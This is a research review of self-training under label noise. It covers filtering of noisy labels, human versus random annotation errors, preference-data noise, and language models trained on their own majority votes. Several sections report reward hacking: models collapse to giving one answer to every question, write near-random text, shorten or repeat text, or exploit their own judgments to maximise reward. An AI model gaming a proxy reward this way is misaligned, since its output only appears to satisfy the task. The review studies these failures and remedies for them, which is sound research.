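Separation between the classes matters because a model can correct a wrong label only when the example lies well away from the boundary. Das and colleagues illustrated this with 300 examples in 50 dimensions and 40% of the labels flipped. When γ² was 0.5, retraining raised accuracy on new examples from 89% to 97.67%. When γ² was 0.3, accuracy stayed at 68%. The first result also shows that the condition on n/d, which would have required 2,000 examples, is stricter than necessary.

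Retraining changes the kind of label noise as well as the amount. The given labels are equally likely to be wrong everywhere, but the first model's mistakes cluster near the boundary. The proof covers these clustered mistakes too, so errors that depend on the example don't always make self-training fail. But here those errors are left over after training on labels that were wrong at random.

The proof doesn't cover label errors that followed a pattern from the start. Suppose one of the numbers in z measures darkness, and only dark cats are mislabeled. The contributions of the wrong labels no longer cancel, so θ₀ shifts until darkness counts as evidence for "dog". More examples of the same kind make this shift more certain, and the predictions carry it into the second round.

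### Filtering under noise added for privacy

The proof also concerns retraining on all of the model's predictions, whereas SELF and similar filters use only the labels that match the predictions. Das and colleagues tested both methods with the privacy technique that changes labels at random. DomainNet contains pictures in 345 classes, and AG News contains news articles on four topics. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

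| | Original model | Retrained on all predictions | Retrained on matching labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 23.53 | 24.42 | 29.98 |
| DomainNet | 23.60 | 29.23 | 36.30 |
| AG News | 69.21 | 75.63 | 80.95 |

Retraining only on examples whose labels matched the model's predictions raised accuracy by 6.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 11.7 on AG News. Retraining on every prediction raised it about a seventh as much on CIFAR-100 and about half as much on AG News. Das and colleagues prove results only for this less effective method and list an analysis of the other as future work.

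The AG News result shows how much random noise a model can tolerate. Only 35.5% of the labels were right, but the wrong labels were spread evenly over the other three topics, at about 21.5% each. The right topic was therefore still the most common label in any large group of similar articles. The filter kept 32% of the labels, and 76% of those were right.

On DomainNet, adjusting the loss for the known label-flip rates raised the original model's accuracy from 23.60% to 31.23%. After filtering, the adjusted model reached 36.07%, but this was no better than the filtered model without the adjustment. When errors are random, filtering can apparently compensate for a lack of information about the flip rates.

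### Wrong votes that cancel out

A similar cancellation can protect a language model that trains on its own majority votes. Wang and colleagues showed that collecting more votes on a question can't correct an answer that the model wrongly favors. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that looking at one question at a time is misleading, because each training step combines many questions and changes weights that all of them share.

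In the main training runs, the model answered each of 256 math questions 16 times before every step. Training then made answers more likely if they matched a target, which was either the majority answer or the "gold" answer from an answer key. In steps with 64 to 128 questions, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In one batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, yet the combined step still made right answers more likely on 82% of them.

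A wrong target therefore does little harm by itself, and the damage depends on whether many wrong targets push in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues divide the majority-vote step into a part along the gold step and a part at right angles to it. They call the length of the second part, relative to the gold step, the misdirection R:

R² = ε × (s_e² / s_g²) × (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

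B is the number of questions and ε the share with a wrong majority answer. The error on one such question has typical size s_e, and one question's gold contribution has typical size s_g. The alignment ρ_e is roughly the average cosine between the errors on two questions. It is 0 if the errors have no common direction and 1 if they are identical. The alignment of the gold contributions, ρ_g, works the same way.

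Wilson and colleagues measured a ρ_g of 0.022 for the model Qwen3-4B-Base on questions whose majority answer was right. Suppose that ρ_g has this value, that 40% of 256 questions have a wrong majority answer (ε = 0.4), and that s_e equals s_g. If the errors are unaligned, R² is 0.4/6.61 and R is about 0.25. The step then turns by 14 degrees, assuming the part along the gold step keeps its full length. If the errors have an alignment ρ_e of 0.045, R is about 0.58 and the step turns by 30 degrees under the same assumption. With ten times as many questions, R falls to 0.08 for unaligned errors but only to 0.57 for aligned ones. For aligned errors, R cannot fall below ε√(ρ_e/ρ_g), or 0.572, however large the batch.

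To test whether real voting errors are aligned, Wilson and colleagues compared steps computed on the same answers with gold and voted targets. The first column of the table compares gold steps from different questions. It shows the best agreement one could expect, since even these steps differ. All figures are cosines, where 1 means the same direction.

| | Gold and gold | Votes and gold | Estimate for unlimited questions |
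|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

Estimates above 1 are due to sampling error. On all five models, any difference in direction between the majority-vote step and the gold step was too small to detect with this data. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the errors were about as unaligned as those from a random reward.

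The clearest evidence comes from wrong rewards that Wilson and colleagues created themselves. They reversed some of the gold judgments of Qwen3-1.7B-Base's answers, either at random or by a shared rule that marked the longest right answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as right. The table gives the estimated cosine with the gold direction.

| Judgments reversed | At random | By answer length |
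|---|---|---|
| about 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| about 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| about 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

Randomly reversing labels at a rate ε shortens the expected step to 1 − 2ε of its length, the same factor as in the proof by Das and colleagues. At 30%, the step keeps only 40% of its length but still points the right way. Reversing the same number of labels based on answer length turned the step slightly away from the gold direction. Errors with a common pattern damaged the direction more at a 10% rate than random errors did at 30%.

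Even aligned errors misdirect training only if they are large and point away from the gold step, because an error along the gold step changes only the step's length. A learned reward model's errors were about as aligned as the length rule's, yet its step had a cosine of 0.982 with the gold direction.

The measurements also leave out some firmly learned mistakes. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, the gold step is zero, so Wilson and colleagues had to exclude the question. They also excluded questions with 16 right answers, and together these exclusions removed 92 of 256 questions for Qwen3-4B-Base. A vote can still reward the most common wrong answer to a question that the model never gets right, so the excluded questions may contain the kind of error that a self-filter misses.

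Wilson and colleagues stress that their result describes single training steps and doesn't show where a whole run will end. Errors from different steps were slightly aligned, with an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.40 for steps using gold answers. After 20 steps, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer on 500 new problems had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% when trained on voted answers and to 84.5% when trained on gold answers. Wilson and colleagues expect self-generated labels to fail where many questions involve the same misconception.

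### What people get wrong together

The random reversals and the length rule are both artificial, and people's errors could be closer to either. In the human labels that Wei and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10, three workers labeled each picture, with measured error rates of 17% to 18%. If the workers had erred independently, about 44% of the pictures would have had at least one wrong label. The actual figure was 40.2%, so the errors were concentrated on fewer pictures.

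All three workers also chose the same wrong class on about 240 of the 50,000 pictures. If their errors had been independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, this would have happened on only three or four. Much of the overlap could come from confusion between similar classes, such as trucks and automobiles, but the concentration of errors on certain pictures suggests that some pictures are also easier to mislabel than others of the same class.

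The label errors in CIFAR-100N, the version with a hundred classes, follow stronger patterns. Each picture got its label from one worker, who first chose a broad group and then a class within it. About 40% of the labels were wrong. Each class has 500 pictures, but workers used "man" at least 750 times and "streetcar" only about 200 times. For streetcars, shrews and pine trees, the most common label was a wrong one. A network that learns the most common label for each kind of picture will learn these mistakes, even if it resists memorizing individual labels.

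### How the methods score on human labels

In 2026, Fan and Li tabulated results on these human labels, partly from earlier work and partly from their own runs. One version of CIFAR-10N uses the majority vote of the three workers, and another uses a single worker's label. The hardest version, "worst", uses a wrong label wherever at least one worker gave one. The table shows TRACE combined with ANNE, a 2025 method that selects labels partly based on similar pictures. Test accuracy is in percent.

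| | Majority vote, 9% wrong | One worker, 17% wrong | Worst, 40% wrong | CIFAR-100N, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.8 | 83.8 | 67.7 | 47.8 |
| Co-teaching | 89.9 | 87.8 | 62.3 | 40.5 |
| DivideMix | 93.2 | 92.8 | 89.2 | 55.2 |
| Robust LR | 95.4 | 94.9 | 92.3 | 62.3 |
| ANNE with TRACE | 96.8 | 96.2 | 93.5 | 66.6 |

Self-filtering also works on human label errors, not just artificial noise. On the worst set, DivideMix beat ordinary training by more than 21 points, and the best method beat it by almost 26. Both methods rely on the networks' own predictions and use no checked labels for training. With ten classes that mostly look different, human errors leave enough evidence for a network to find the right class.

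Co-teaching is the exception. It added 25 points under 50% symmetric noise in its original experiments, but it scored five points below ordinary training on the worst set and seven points below on CIFAR-100N, possibly because it discards pictures with high losses. If people mostly mislabel ambiguous pictures, it also discards correctly labeled ambiguous pictures that the network needs to learn from.

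The size of that shortfall is uncertain because scores for ordinary training vary widely. Fan and Li list 47.8% on CIFAR-100N, while Das and colleagues reached 55.47% with the same type of network. This difference of almost eight points is larger than the gap between Co-teaching and ordinary training. Fan and Li average the last ten epochs, when a network may have memorized many wrong labels, whereas Das and colleagues used clean validation data to help decide when to stop training.

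Comparisons within Fan and Li's results are safer. The next table shows three methods on CIFAR-100 with artificial noise and with human labels.

| | 50% symmetric | 40% pair | 40% instance-dependent, simulated | 40% human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivideMix | 74.2 | 52.3 | 76.1 | 55.2 |
| Robust LR | 74.6 | 76.1 | 77.2 | 62.3 |
| ANNE with TRACE | 78.8 | 67.2 | 79.3 | 66.6 |

These methods scored 12 to 19 points lower with human labels than with symmetric noise, although fewer of the human labels were wrong. On CIFAR-10, the gap was only three to five points with the worst set of human labels. SELF also lost 13 points on CIFAR-100 when the noise changed from symmetric to asymmetric, so its symmetric results probably overstate how well it would do on human labels.

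All three methods handled simulated instance-dependent noise at least as well as symmetric noise. The simulation evidently misses something important about human errors, possibly that in some classes the wrong label outnumbers the right one. Good results on this simulated noise are therefore weak evidence that a method can handle people's mistakes.

Some of the accuracy lost with human labels may come from workers and the official labels following different conventions, rather than from a failure to learn. If workers write "man" for a man holding a flatfish and the network learns to do the same, the test counts its answer as wrong because it uses the official labels. Filtering cannot fix this mismatch, which is probably more common with a hundred overlapping classes than with ten.

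### Preferences, where the right label is uncertain

Disagreement about conventions is a bigger problem in preference data. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Cleanlab, a software package based on confident learning, to look for suspect labels in five public datasets.

| | Source of the labels | Flagged as suspect |
|---|---|---|
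| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

A label is flagged when a model's prediction contradicts it strongly enough, but that is far from proof that the label is wrong. If 60 of 100 people would prefer response A and the other 40 response B, a perfect model predicts A, and 40% of honest labels contradict it. The share of labels flagged also depends on the model and the test. In their work on targeted human labeling, Xu and colleagues checked HH-RLHF with a reward model, which disagreed with 25% of the labels, compared with 39% for Cleanlab.

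The figure for HH-RLHF may also be high because the tool seems to have judged each response separately, since it examined 321,600 items, about twice the number of pairs in the dataset. A good response can lose to a better one, and its "rejected" label can then look wrong when the response is judged alone. This would help explain why so few labels were flagged in HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, which score each response individually.

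*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates noise, which is disagreement that comes from inattention or unclear instructions, from signal, which is disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experience. The paper recommends recording the signal. A filter based on a model's predictions can't distinguish the two, so if it drops every label to which the model assigns a low probability, it removes the views of minorities along with careless mistakes.

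People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. If each person had a stable preference and each judgment had the same independent chance of error, the error rate would be 20%, since two judgments would then agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. With so few comparisons, the result is consistent with error rates from about 12% to 31%.

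However, the chance of an error varies from pair to pair and is highest when the choice is close. Choices that participants had first rated as only "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the paper tested models only on those rated "much better".

Repeating a judgment reveals only some kinds of error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) divides a labeling error into three parts: the difficulty of the example, the lasting tendencies of the annotator, and noise that varies between sessions. Asking the same person again can reveal session noise, and asking other people can reveal one annotator's tendencies. Neither helps much if the example misleads nearly everyone. The paper's example is the sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", in which either the bird or the cage could be the one that talks. Most people will assume it is the bird, so if the writer meant the cage, adding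 annotators won't correct the label.

Patterned errors can be easier to undo than random ones if someone knows roughly what causes them. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate flip probability ε for each pair from the length of the responses, how predictable their text is, and how strongly the model prefers one of them. If p is the probability that the true preference matches the label, the probability of seeing that label is

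(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

When ε is 0.5, this equals 0.5 for any p, so the label has no influence on training. When ε is above 0.5, training can move toward the response that the annotator rejected.

They tested the method by reversing 40% of the preferences in UltraFeedback according to a formula based on such features. A small language model trained this way then picked the preferred response in 70.8% of test pairs, compared with 51.9% for standard training and 54.1% for the best of the other methods, several of which assume a fixed flip rate. Their method used only response length to find the reversed pairs. But it assumed the same kind of formula that had produced the errors, so the experiment shows what the method can do given a good guess about their cause. With no reversals added, it beat the next best method by 2.3 points.

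Pan and colleagues also tested their filter on artificial reversals, which they added to the three datasets with the fewest flags. They acknowledge that the filter may fail when errors resemble a genuine pattern in the data. Preference data has no equivalent of CIFAR-100N, with its agreed right answers, so it is hard to measure how often that happens.

### The same filter on random and human errors

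Most comparisons between random and human noise involve several methods and training setups at once. Das and colleagues came closest to isolating the difference, by applying the filter that keeps matching labels to both versions of CIFAR-100:

| | Original network | Retrained on matching labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 46% of labels right | 44.53 | 51.30 | 6.8 |
| Random errors, 68% of labels right | 55.75 | 59.47 | 3.7 |
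| Human errors, 60% of labels right | 55.47 | 57.68 | 2.2 |

The human labels fall between the two random sets in accuracy, but filtering helped less on them than on either. The original networks were trained differently, so this comparison is approximate. Retraining on all predictions gained 1.4 points on the human labels, which is the closest thing to a test of the proof when its assumptions don't hold.

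The proof, the tests with random noise and the results with human labels all show that a model can become more accurate by using its own predictions to judge or replace its labels, so the benefit is not limited to random noise. The size of the benefit varies because the proof assumes independent errors and most tests use them, while people often make the same mistake on the same kind of example. The difference is small for ten distinct classes and large for a hundred similar ones.

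The noise rate is therefore a poor guide to how far a filter can be trusted. On CIFAR-100, a 40% rate of human errors did more harm than a 50% rate of random ones. A better guide is whether the right label is still the most common one within each group of examples that the model treats as alike. Average accuracy isn't enough to check this, because a method can gain several points overall while learning to mislabel most streetcars.

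## What happens when language models train on their own majority votes

A network that only filters labels can drop the wrong label on a streetcar, but it can't replace it. All its targets come from the given labels, and SELF goes back to the full original set in every round. A language model that trains on its own majority votes has no given answers to accept or reject. The majority answer becomes the target, and each new vote comes from a model that has already trained on the results of earlier votes.

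Training a model repeatedly on its own majority votes might still make it more accurate, since learning from easy questions can improve its answers to harder ones, as it did for SELF's unusual kitten. It might instead only make the model more certain of the answers it gave most often at the start. Experiments show both effects, along with a worse outcome in which the model gives every question the same answer.

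### How test-time reinforcement learning works

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task, each attempt gets a numerical reward, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. TTRL applies this to the very questions on which the model will be tested, without using their answers:

1. The model attempts a question many times, writing out its working, and the most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label.
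2. An attempt gets a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Training raises the probability of attempts with above-average rewards and lowers the probability of the others.
4. When the question comes up again, the updated model votes afresh.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues independently developed nearly the same method in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), using 32 attempts per question. In their version, each attempt's weight in the update is its reward minus the average reward. If 20 of the 32 attempts answer "12", the average reward is 0.625, so each of those 20 has a weight of +0.375 and each of the others has a weight of −0.625. The weights are the same whether or not the majority answer is right. If all 32 attempts agree, every weight is zero and the question no longer changes the model.

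### What the votes add

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, applied TTRL to five sets of mathematics problems. They measured the accuracy of single attempts and the share of problems the model solved at least once in 4 to 16 attempts. The table shows their results as percentages, averaged over the five sets.

| | Single attempts, before | After | Solved at least once, before | After |
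|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 27.3 | 38.0 | 49.6 | 47.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 27.6 | 33.2 | 46.3 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.7 | 46.9 | 56.8 | 52.2 |

Accuracy on single attempts rose by 6 to 17 points, which is a lot for a method that uses no reference answers. But the number of problems solved at least once in repeated attempts fell for all three models. They became more reliable on problems they could already solve some of the time, and lost some right answers they used to find only occasionally.

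Shafayat and colleagues similarly found that the trained model's majority vote was only modestly more accurate than the untrained model's. Most of TTRL's benefit therefore seems to be that a single attempt by the trained model is about as accurate as a majority vote was before training.

### Early gains, then a decline

Shafayat and colleagues also tried using majority votes in place of answer keys in ordinary training, where the test problems differ from the training problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, and tested it on three sets of contest problems.

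At its peak, training on majority votes roughly doubled the model's accuracy on the new problems. With 12,000 training problems from MATH, or 919 from past AIME contests, it did about as well as training with the right answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, it kept pace at first but peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of the accuracy that training with the right answers eventually reached. Accuracy then fell sharply. The same happened on MATH when training continued past two epochs.

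The reward jumped just as accuracy fell. The model had started to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This maximizes the reward because every vote is then unanimous.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found the same rise and fall when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with each of five rewards that a model can generate without an answer key. One was the majority vote, and the other four measured the model's confidence in the tokens it wrote.

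The rewards failed in different ways. One multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in an attempt, which favors short attempts, so the model's answers got shorter. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.35, while a hundred have less than 0.0001. Two other rewards averaged the uncertainty per token, and the model learned to repeat predictable text. Performance declined more slowly with majority voting and with self-certainty, which compares the model's predictions with a uniform guess over all tokens.

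He and colleagues then varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of attempts and the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Nearly every run still declined eventually. Combining the most stable settings only postponed the collapse to about step 1,000, or roughly four epochs.

### Why training sharpens the first opinion

He and colleagues explain both the rise and the fall by what they call sharpening, in which training concentrates probability on answers that the model already favors. Their argument starts from the usual objective of reinforcement learning for language models, which is to earn reward without moving too far from the earlier model. A number β sets how much such movement costs. Let p be the probability that an attempt ends in the majority answer. If the reward stayed fixed and the model optimized this objective fully, the new probability would be

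new p = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). Suppose that factor is 3 and the majority answer starts with a probability of 40%. Its probability rises to 67% after one update, 86% after two and 95% after three. A real training step also raises the probability, but by less than a full update.

He and colleagues prove that the probability p of the majority answer approaches 100% if that answer never changes and training keeps raising p. The model then produces only the solutions from before training that end in that answer, in their original proportions. Training therefore helps if the first majority answer is right, but otherwise it entrenches the mistake.

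The proof assumes that the majority answer never changes, so only experiments can show how often that is true. He et al. trained the model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, for 100 epochs each, using a confidence reward instead of votes. On 22 of the problems, the model's most likely answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. On two problems the answer changed from wrong to right, and on one it changed from right to wrong.

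On a single question, repeated self-training mostly keeps the model's first answer. It can still help with other questions, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. In another experiment, He and colleagues trained the model separately on six problems for which the best-rewarded attempt was usually wrong. Its answers to two other problems still changed from wrong to right. This fits Wilson and colleagues' finding that one wrong vote does little harm when it shares no direction with the others. But the same two problems had also changed to right in the earlier experiment, so their answers may have been unusually easy to change.

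### When every question gets the same answer

Accuracy collapses when one answer spreads from question to question. If training instead sharpened the model's answers to each question separately, so that every question kept its first majority answer, accuracy would end up close to that of the starting model's votes, which is usually higher than that of its single attempts.

Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on its own majority votes for 7,500 MATH problems. By the end, nearly all of its answers were "1". Accuracy had fallen from 44.0% to 2.4%, while the average reward had risen from 1.354 to 1.996. The highest possible reward was apparently 2, with one point for matching the vote and one for a readable format. About 2.4% of the problems have the answer 1, so the model was probably right on those and wrong on the rest.

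A simplified model of the final answer offers an explanation for how "1" spreads across questions. Some of the weights that make "1" more or less likely affect every question. If "1" wins slightly more votes than any other answer, training raises its probability on every question, and it wins more votes in the next round. Once all attempts agree, they contribute nothing to the update, so training can't correct the answer. If a rare attempt gives a different answer, it scores below average, and training makes that answer less likely. This is confirmation bias across the whole dataset, and it doesn't depend on the right answers to individual questions.

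The final answer is also the easiest part of an attempt to change, because the penalty for moving away from the starting model adds up over tokens, and the answer takes only one or two tokens while the working takes hundreds. In the training runs, the probabilities of the answer tokens moved sharply away from those of the starting model, while the probabilities of the working moved much more slowly. In one example, the model correctly worked out that a sum was −5/3 and then gave 1 as its answer.

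*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar collapse in Qwen2.5-3B. Majority voting on science questions improved the model at first, but the model collapsed after about 500 steps, and by step 846 it gave 0 as its final answer to every question. In one example, it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, and in another it derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel, but it then answered 0 in both. Both attempts got the full reward because all the other attempts at the same question also gave 0.

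The model was evidently still able to solve these two problems. Two examples are too few to show how often that was true, and the collapsed model in Shafayat and colleagues' study wrote nearly random text instead of working through the problems.

### What sets the time of collapse

He et al. attribute the timing of collapse mainly to the starting model, particularly how well its confidence matches its accuracy. They tracked how often the majority vote gave an attempt the same reward as an answer key would have. For Llama-3.1-8B, this reward accuracy collapsed by step 40. A version of the model first trained on example responses improved for a while and collapsed later. Reward accuracy was near zero by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but stayed above 80% throughout for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a fine-tuned model of the same size. This last run does not support their claim that collapse is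 inevitable.

He and colleagues also suggest using the time of collapse to choose models for further training. Under settings that speed up the collapse, the reward accuracy of seven models dropped below 1% after 14 to 195 steps. The models that took longer to collapse also gained more from training with correct answers. The researchers present this as a test that needs no labels, but calculating reward accuracy as they define it requires the correct answers.

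Rahman and colleagues found that whether majority voting worked at all could depend on the starting model. Of the models they tested, only the mathematics specialist Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved steadily. They then trained Llama-3.2-3B on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and 43,500 worked solutions with the reasoning written out. After that, majority voting improved it. Training on solutions to the same problems without the reasoning did not have this effect.

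A bigger model may only delay the drop in accuracy. When Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base for ten epochs, its accuracy rose from 76.3% to 79.8% and then fell to 75.1%.

He and colleagues found that small batches and more attempts per question speed up the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues saw it come earlier on harder problems, and they suggest this is because the model can learn to agree with itself more easily than it can learn to solve them.

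### Why small sets of questions escape

Surprisingly, the model did not collapse when it trained on very few problems. He et al. took random subsets of DAPO, from 32 to 16,384 problems, and trained on each for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the runs on the smaller subsets with three random seeds, and training always collapsed with 512 problems but never with 32.

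The 32-problem run avoided collapse partly because unanimous votes stop training. The model sees each problem 600 times in 600 steps, so it soon gives the same answer to a problem in every attempt, and the updates fade before it can learn to give one answer to every problem. Shafayat and colleagues proposed this explanation for training on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, which they contrasted with a large dataset's constant supply of new problems. It can't be the full explanation, because the model saw each problem about 37 times in the 512-problem run and still collapsed.

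He et al. add that training on a few problems changes the model only locally. The 512-problem run moved the model's output probabilities about twice as far from their starting point as the 32-problem run did. This supports the idea, but a twofold difference seems small given how different the outcomes were.

Another experiment used a set of 32 problems on which the starting model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After about 100 training steps, every pseudo-label was wrong. Accuracy on two other sets, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, still rose.

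The model improved on other problems but kept its wrong answers to the ones it trained on, so this result is not self-correction. In TTRL, the training questions are also the test questions, so even though a small set protects the model from collapse, the user can still get its initial wrong answers. Wang and colleagues' run on AIME25 had the same problem.

### Remedies that slow the collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the collapse, though this doesn't address its cause. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 170 problems with correct answers, and stopped when accuracy on those peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at almost the same step, so a small clean set was enough to decide when to stop.

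Shafayat and colleagues also tried training on only the easiest third of DAPO. The starting model's own votes can be used to pick these problems, since a larger majority usually means an easier question. Training stayed stable for three epochs and reached about the same accuracy as training on all of DAPO with correct answers. They describe this as delaying the collapse.

Collecting more votes didn't help when Ye and colleagues tested it in a version of their method. Raising the number of attempts per question from 8 to 64 made each step take five times as long, but average accuracy over nine benchmarks stayed at 34.4%.

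Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, adapted two ideas from earlier work on self-training. In one, the model answers both a question and a rephrased version of it, and the majority answer to each version becomes the target for the other. A mistake that depends on the wording then earns no reward, because the other version produces a different majority answer.

The other idea is to use a slowly changing teacher, as in Mean Teacher. The student trains on the teacher's majority votes, and the teacher follows the student quickly at first and more slowly later. The original Mean Teacher also trained the student on given labels, but here the teacher's votes are the only targets.

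The table shows accuracy in percent for Qwen3-8B-Base after training on MATH problems.

| | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.4 | 27.8 | 20.9 | 3.8 |
| Majority votes | 79.8 | 89.8 | 49.1 | 15.8 |
| Votes across rephrased questions | 81.2 | 93.7 | 51.2 | 15.1 |
| Slowly changing teacher | 80.8 | 92.4 | 53.5 | 14.5 |
| Both | 81.4 | 91.0 | 54.1 | 13.3 |
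| Right answers | 82.6 | 87.3 | 54.2 | 17.2 |

Both ideas improved on plain voting in three of the four tests and did slightly worse on AIME 2024. Across their mathematics benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues report an average improvement of 3.31% over other methods that don't use reference answers, and 7.49% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They also report that training did not collapse.

But neither idea removes the reward for giving every question the same answer. A model that always answers "1" also answers "1" to the rephrased question. The teacher is an average of past students, so if the student keeps answering "1", the teacher will eventually vote for it too. Both ideas should therefore delay the deterioration rather than prevent it. Ye and colleagues found this for rephrasing, which also eventually deteriorated in their ten-epoch run. They did not run the version with the teacher.

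### Remedies that cut the feedback loop

A more drastic option is to vote only once. Shafayat and colleagues had the starting model vote on every question, stored the results, and used them as targets throughout training. A model that answers "1" to everything then earns a reward only where the stored answer is 1. Training was much more stable than with fresh votes, and the model was about as accurate. But the targets can't improve as the model does, so every mistake in the first vote remains a target.

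Rahman and colleagues provide indirect support for fixed targets. They replaced some of the right answers in a training set with the model's most common wrong answer from 96 attempts. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the targets wrong, but Llama models got worse when 50% or more were wrong. Training on wrong targets that favor the model's own mistakes therefore doesn't make every model collapse. Recomputing the targets from the model as it changes adds a separate danger.

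Ye and colleagues still base the reward on fresh votes, but they train the model only on the tokens of its reasoning, not on those of its final answer. The model can therefore increase its reward only by changing the reasoning that leads to the answer. Their method also rewards each answer in proportion to its share of the votes. To get more votes with little extra computation, they show the model pairs of its own solutions and ask for a final answer. The table gives average accuracy over nine benchmarks, in percent.

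| | Majority votes | Masked answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32.6 | 35.2 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 30.9 | 31.2 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4 | 43.3 | 43.9 |

The figures for majority votes come from the best point in each run, before any collapse, so masking's practical advantage is larger than it looks, because masking doesn't require knowing when to stop. With the mask, training stayed stable for ten epochs, and it collapsed again when Ye and colleagues removed the mask. Reducing the vote's influence on the answer tokens to a quarter also prevented collapse. At half, accuracy slowly declined, and at three quarters it collapsed quickly.

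Ye and colleagues offer a proof that masking prevents the collapse. They argue that the vote can no longer reinforce an answer token directly, and that forcing agreement through the reasoning would incur the penalty on many more tokens. But the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training can still change the answer indirectly. The ten-epoch runs are better evidence, but they show only that no collapse happened in that time. Masking also doesn't make the votes more accurate. If most attempts at a question reach the same wrong answer, training still reinforces the reasoning that leads to it.

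Program-checked votes, as in the work of Liao and colleagues, break the loop with outside evidence. Having a model check its own answers can also break it. In work by He and colleagues, a model did this on Countdown, a task of combining given numbers into an expression that equals a target, where checking is much easier than solving. The model wrote an expression and then judged whether it was right, and that judgment became the reward. Around step 200 the judgments became less accurate as the model began to exploit them, but they recovered, and the share of truly correct solutions kept rising. The accuracy of a version trained to follow instructions rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

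Adding another judge does not always prevent collapse, however. Ye and colleagues tried three reward models that score the steps of a solution, and training collapsed within 40 training steps with each of them. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) concludes more generally that rewards are easier to exploit and have more correlated errors when they depend less on independent evidence.

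### Confidence can change while accuracy does not

Self-training can also do damage that an accuracy test doesn't reveal. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions once each, then trained it on its own answers without voting or filtering. They repeated this for five rounds and tested the model on 600 multiple-choice questions after each round.

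Accuracy barely changed, falling from 57.3% to 56.7%. The model was badly overconfident from the start, with an average confidence of 96.3%, so Sumit and colleagues first rescaled its confidence to match its accuracy. After five rounds, with the same rescaling, its confidence was 4.9 points higher than its accuracy. Accuracy also fell on the fifth of questions where it was most confident, from 86.7% to 80.0%, or about eight more mistakes in 120 answers.

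Training a model on its own answers doesn't have to make it more confident. Suppose a model answers "12" with a probability of 0.6 and "15" with a probability of 0.4. If it trains on a randomly sampled answer, 60% of the time that answer is "12" and pushes the model toward "12" by 0.4, and 40% of the time it is "15" and pushes the model away from "12" by 0.6. On average, these pushes cancel. A majority vote over many attempts would nearly always choose "12", so the pushes would no longer cancel and the model would become more confident in "12".

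Sumit and colleagues traced the rise in confidence to training on each answer twice and to a sampling method that left out the least likely tokens. When they trained on each answer once and sampled from all tokens, the model's uncertainty about its answers stayed almost constant over the rounds, though this result comes from a single run. Training on each answer once also kept the most confident answers about as reliable as before, even with the original sampling method.

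They corrected most of the overconfidence without labels. In each round, they rescaled the model's confidence until its average uncertainty matched that of the calibrated starting model, and this worked almost as well as rescaling with the right answers. Like other rescaling, it generally can't fix how the model ranks right and wrong answers by confidence.

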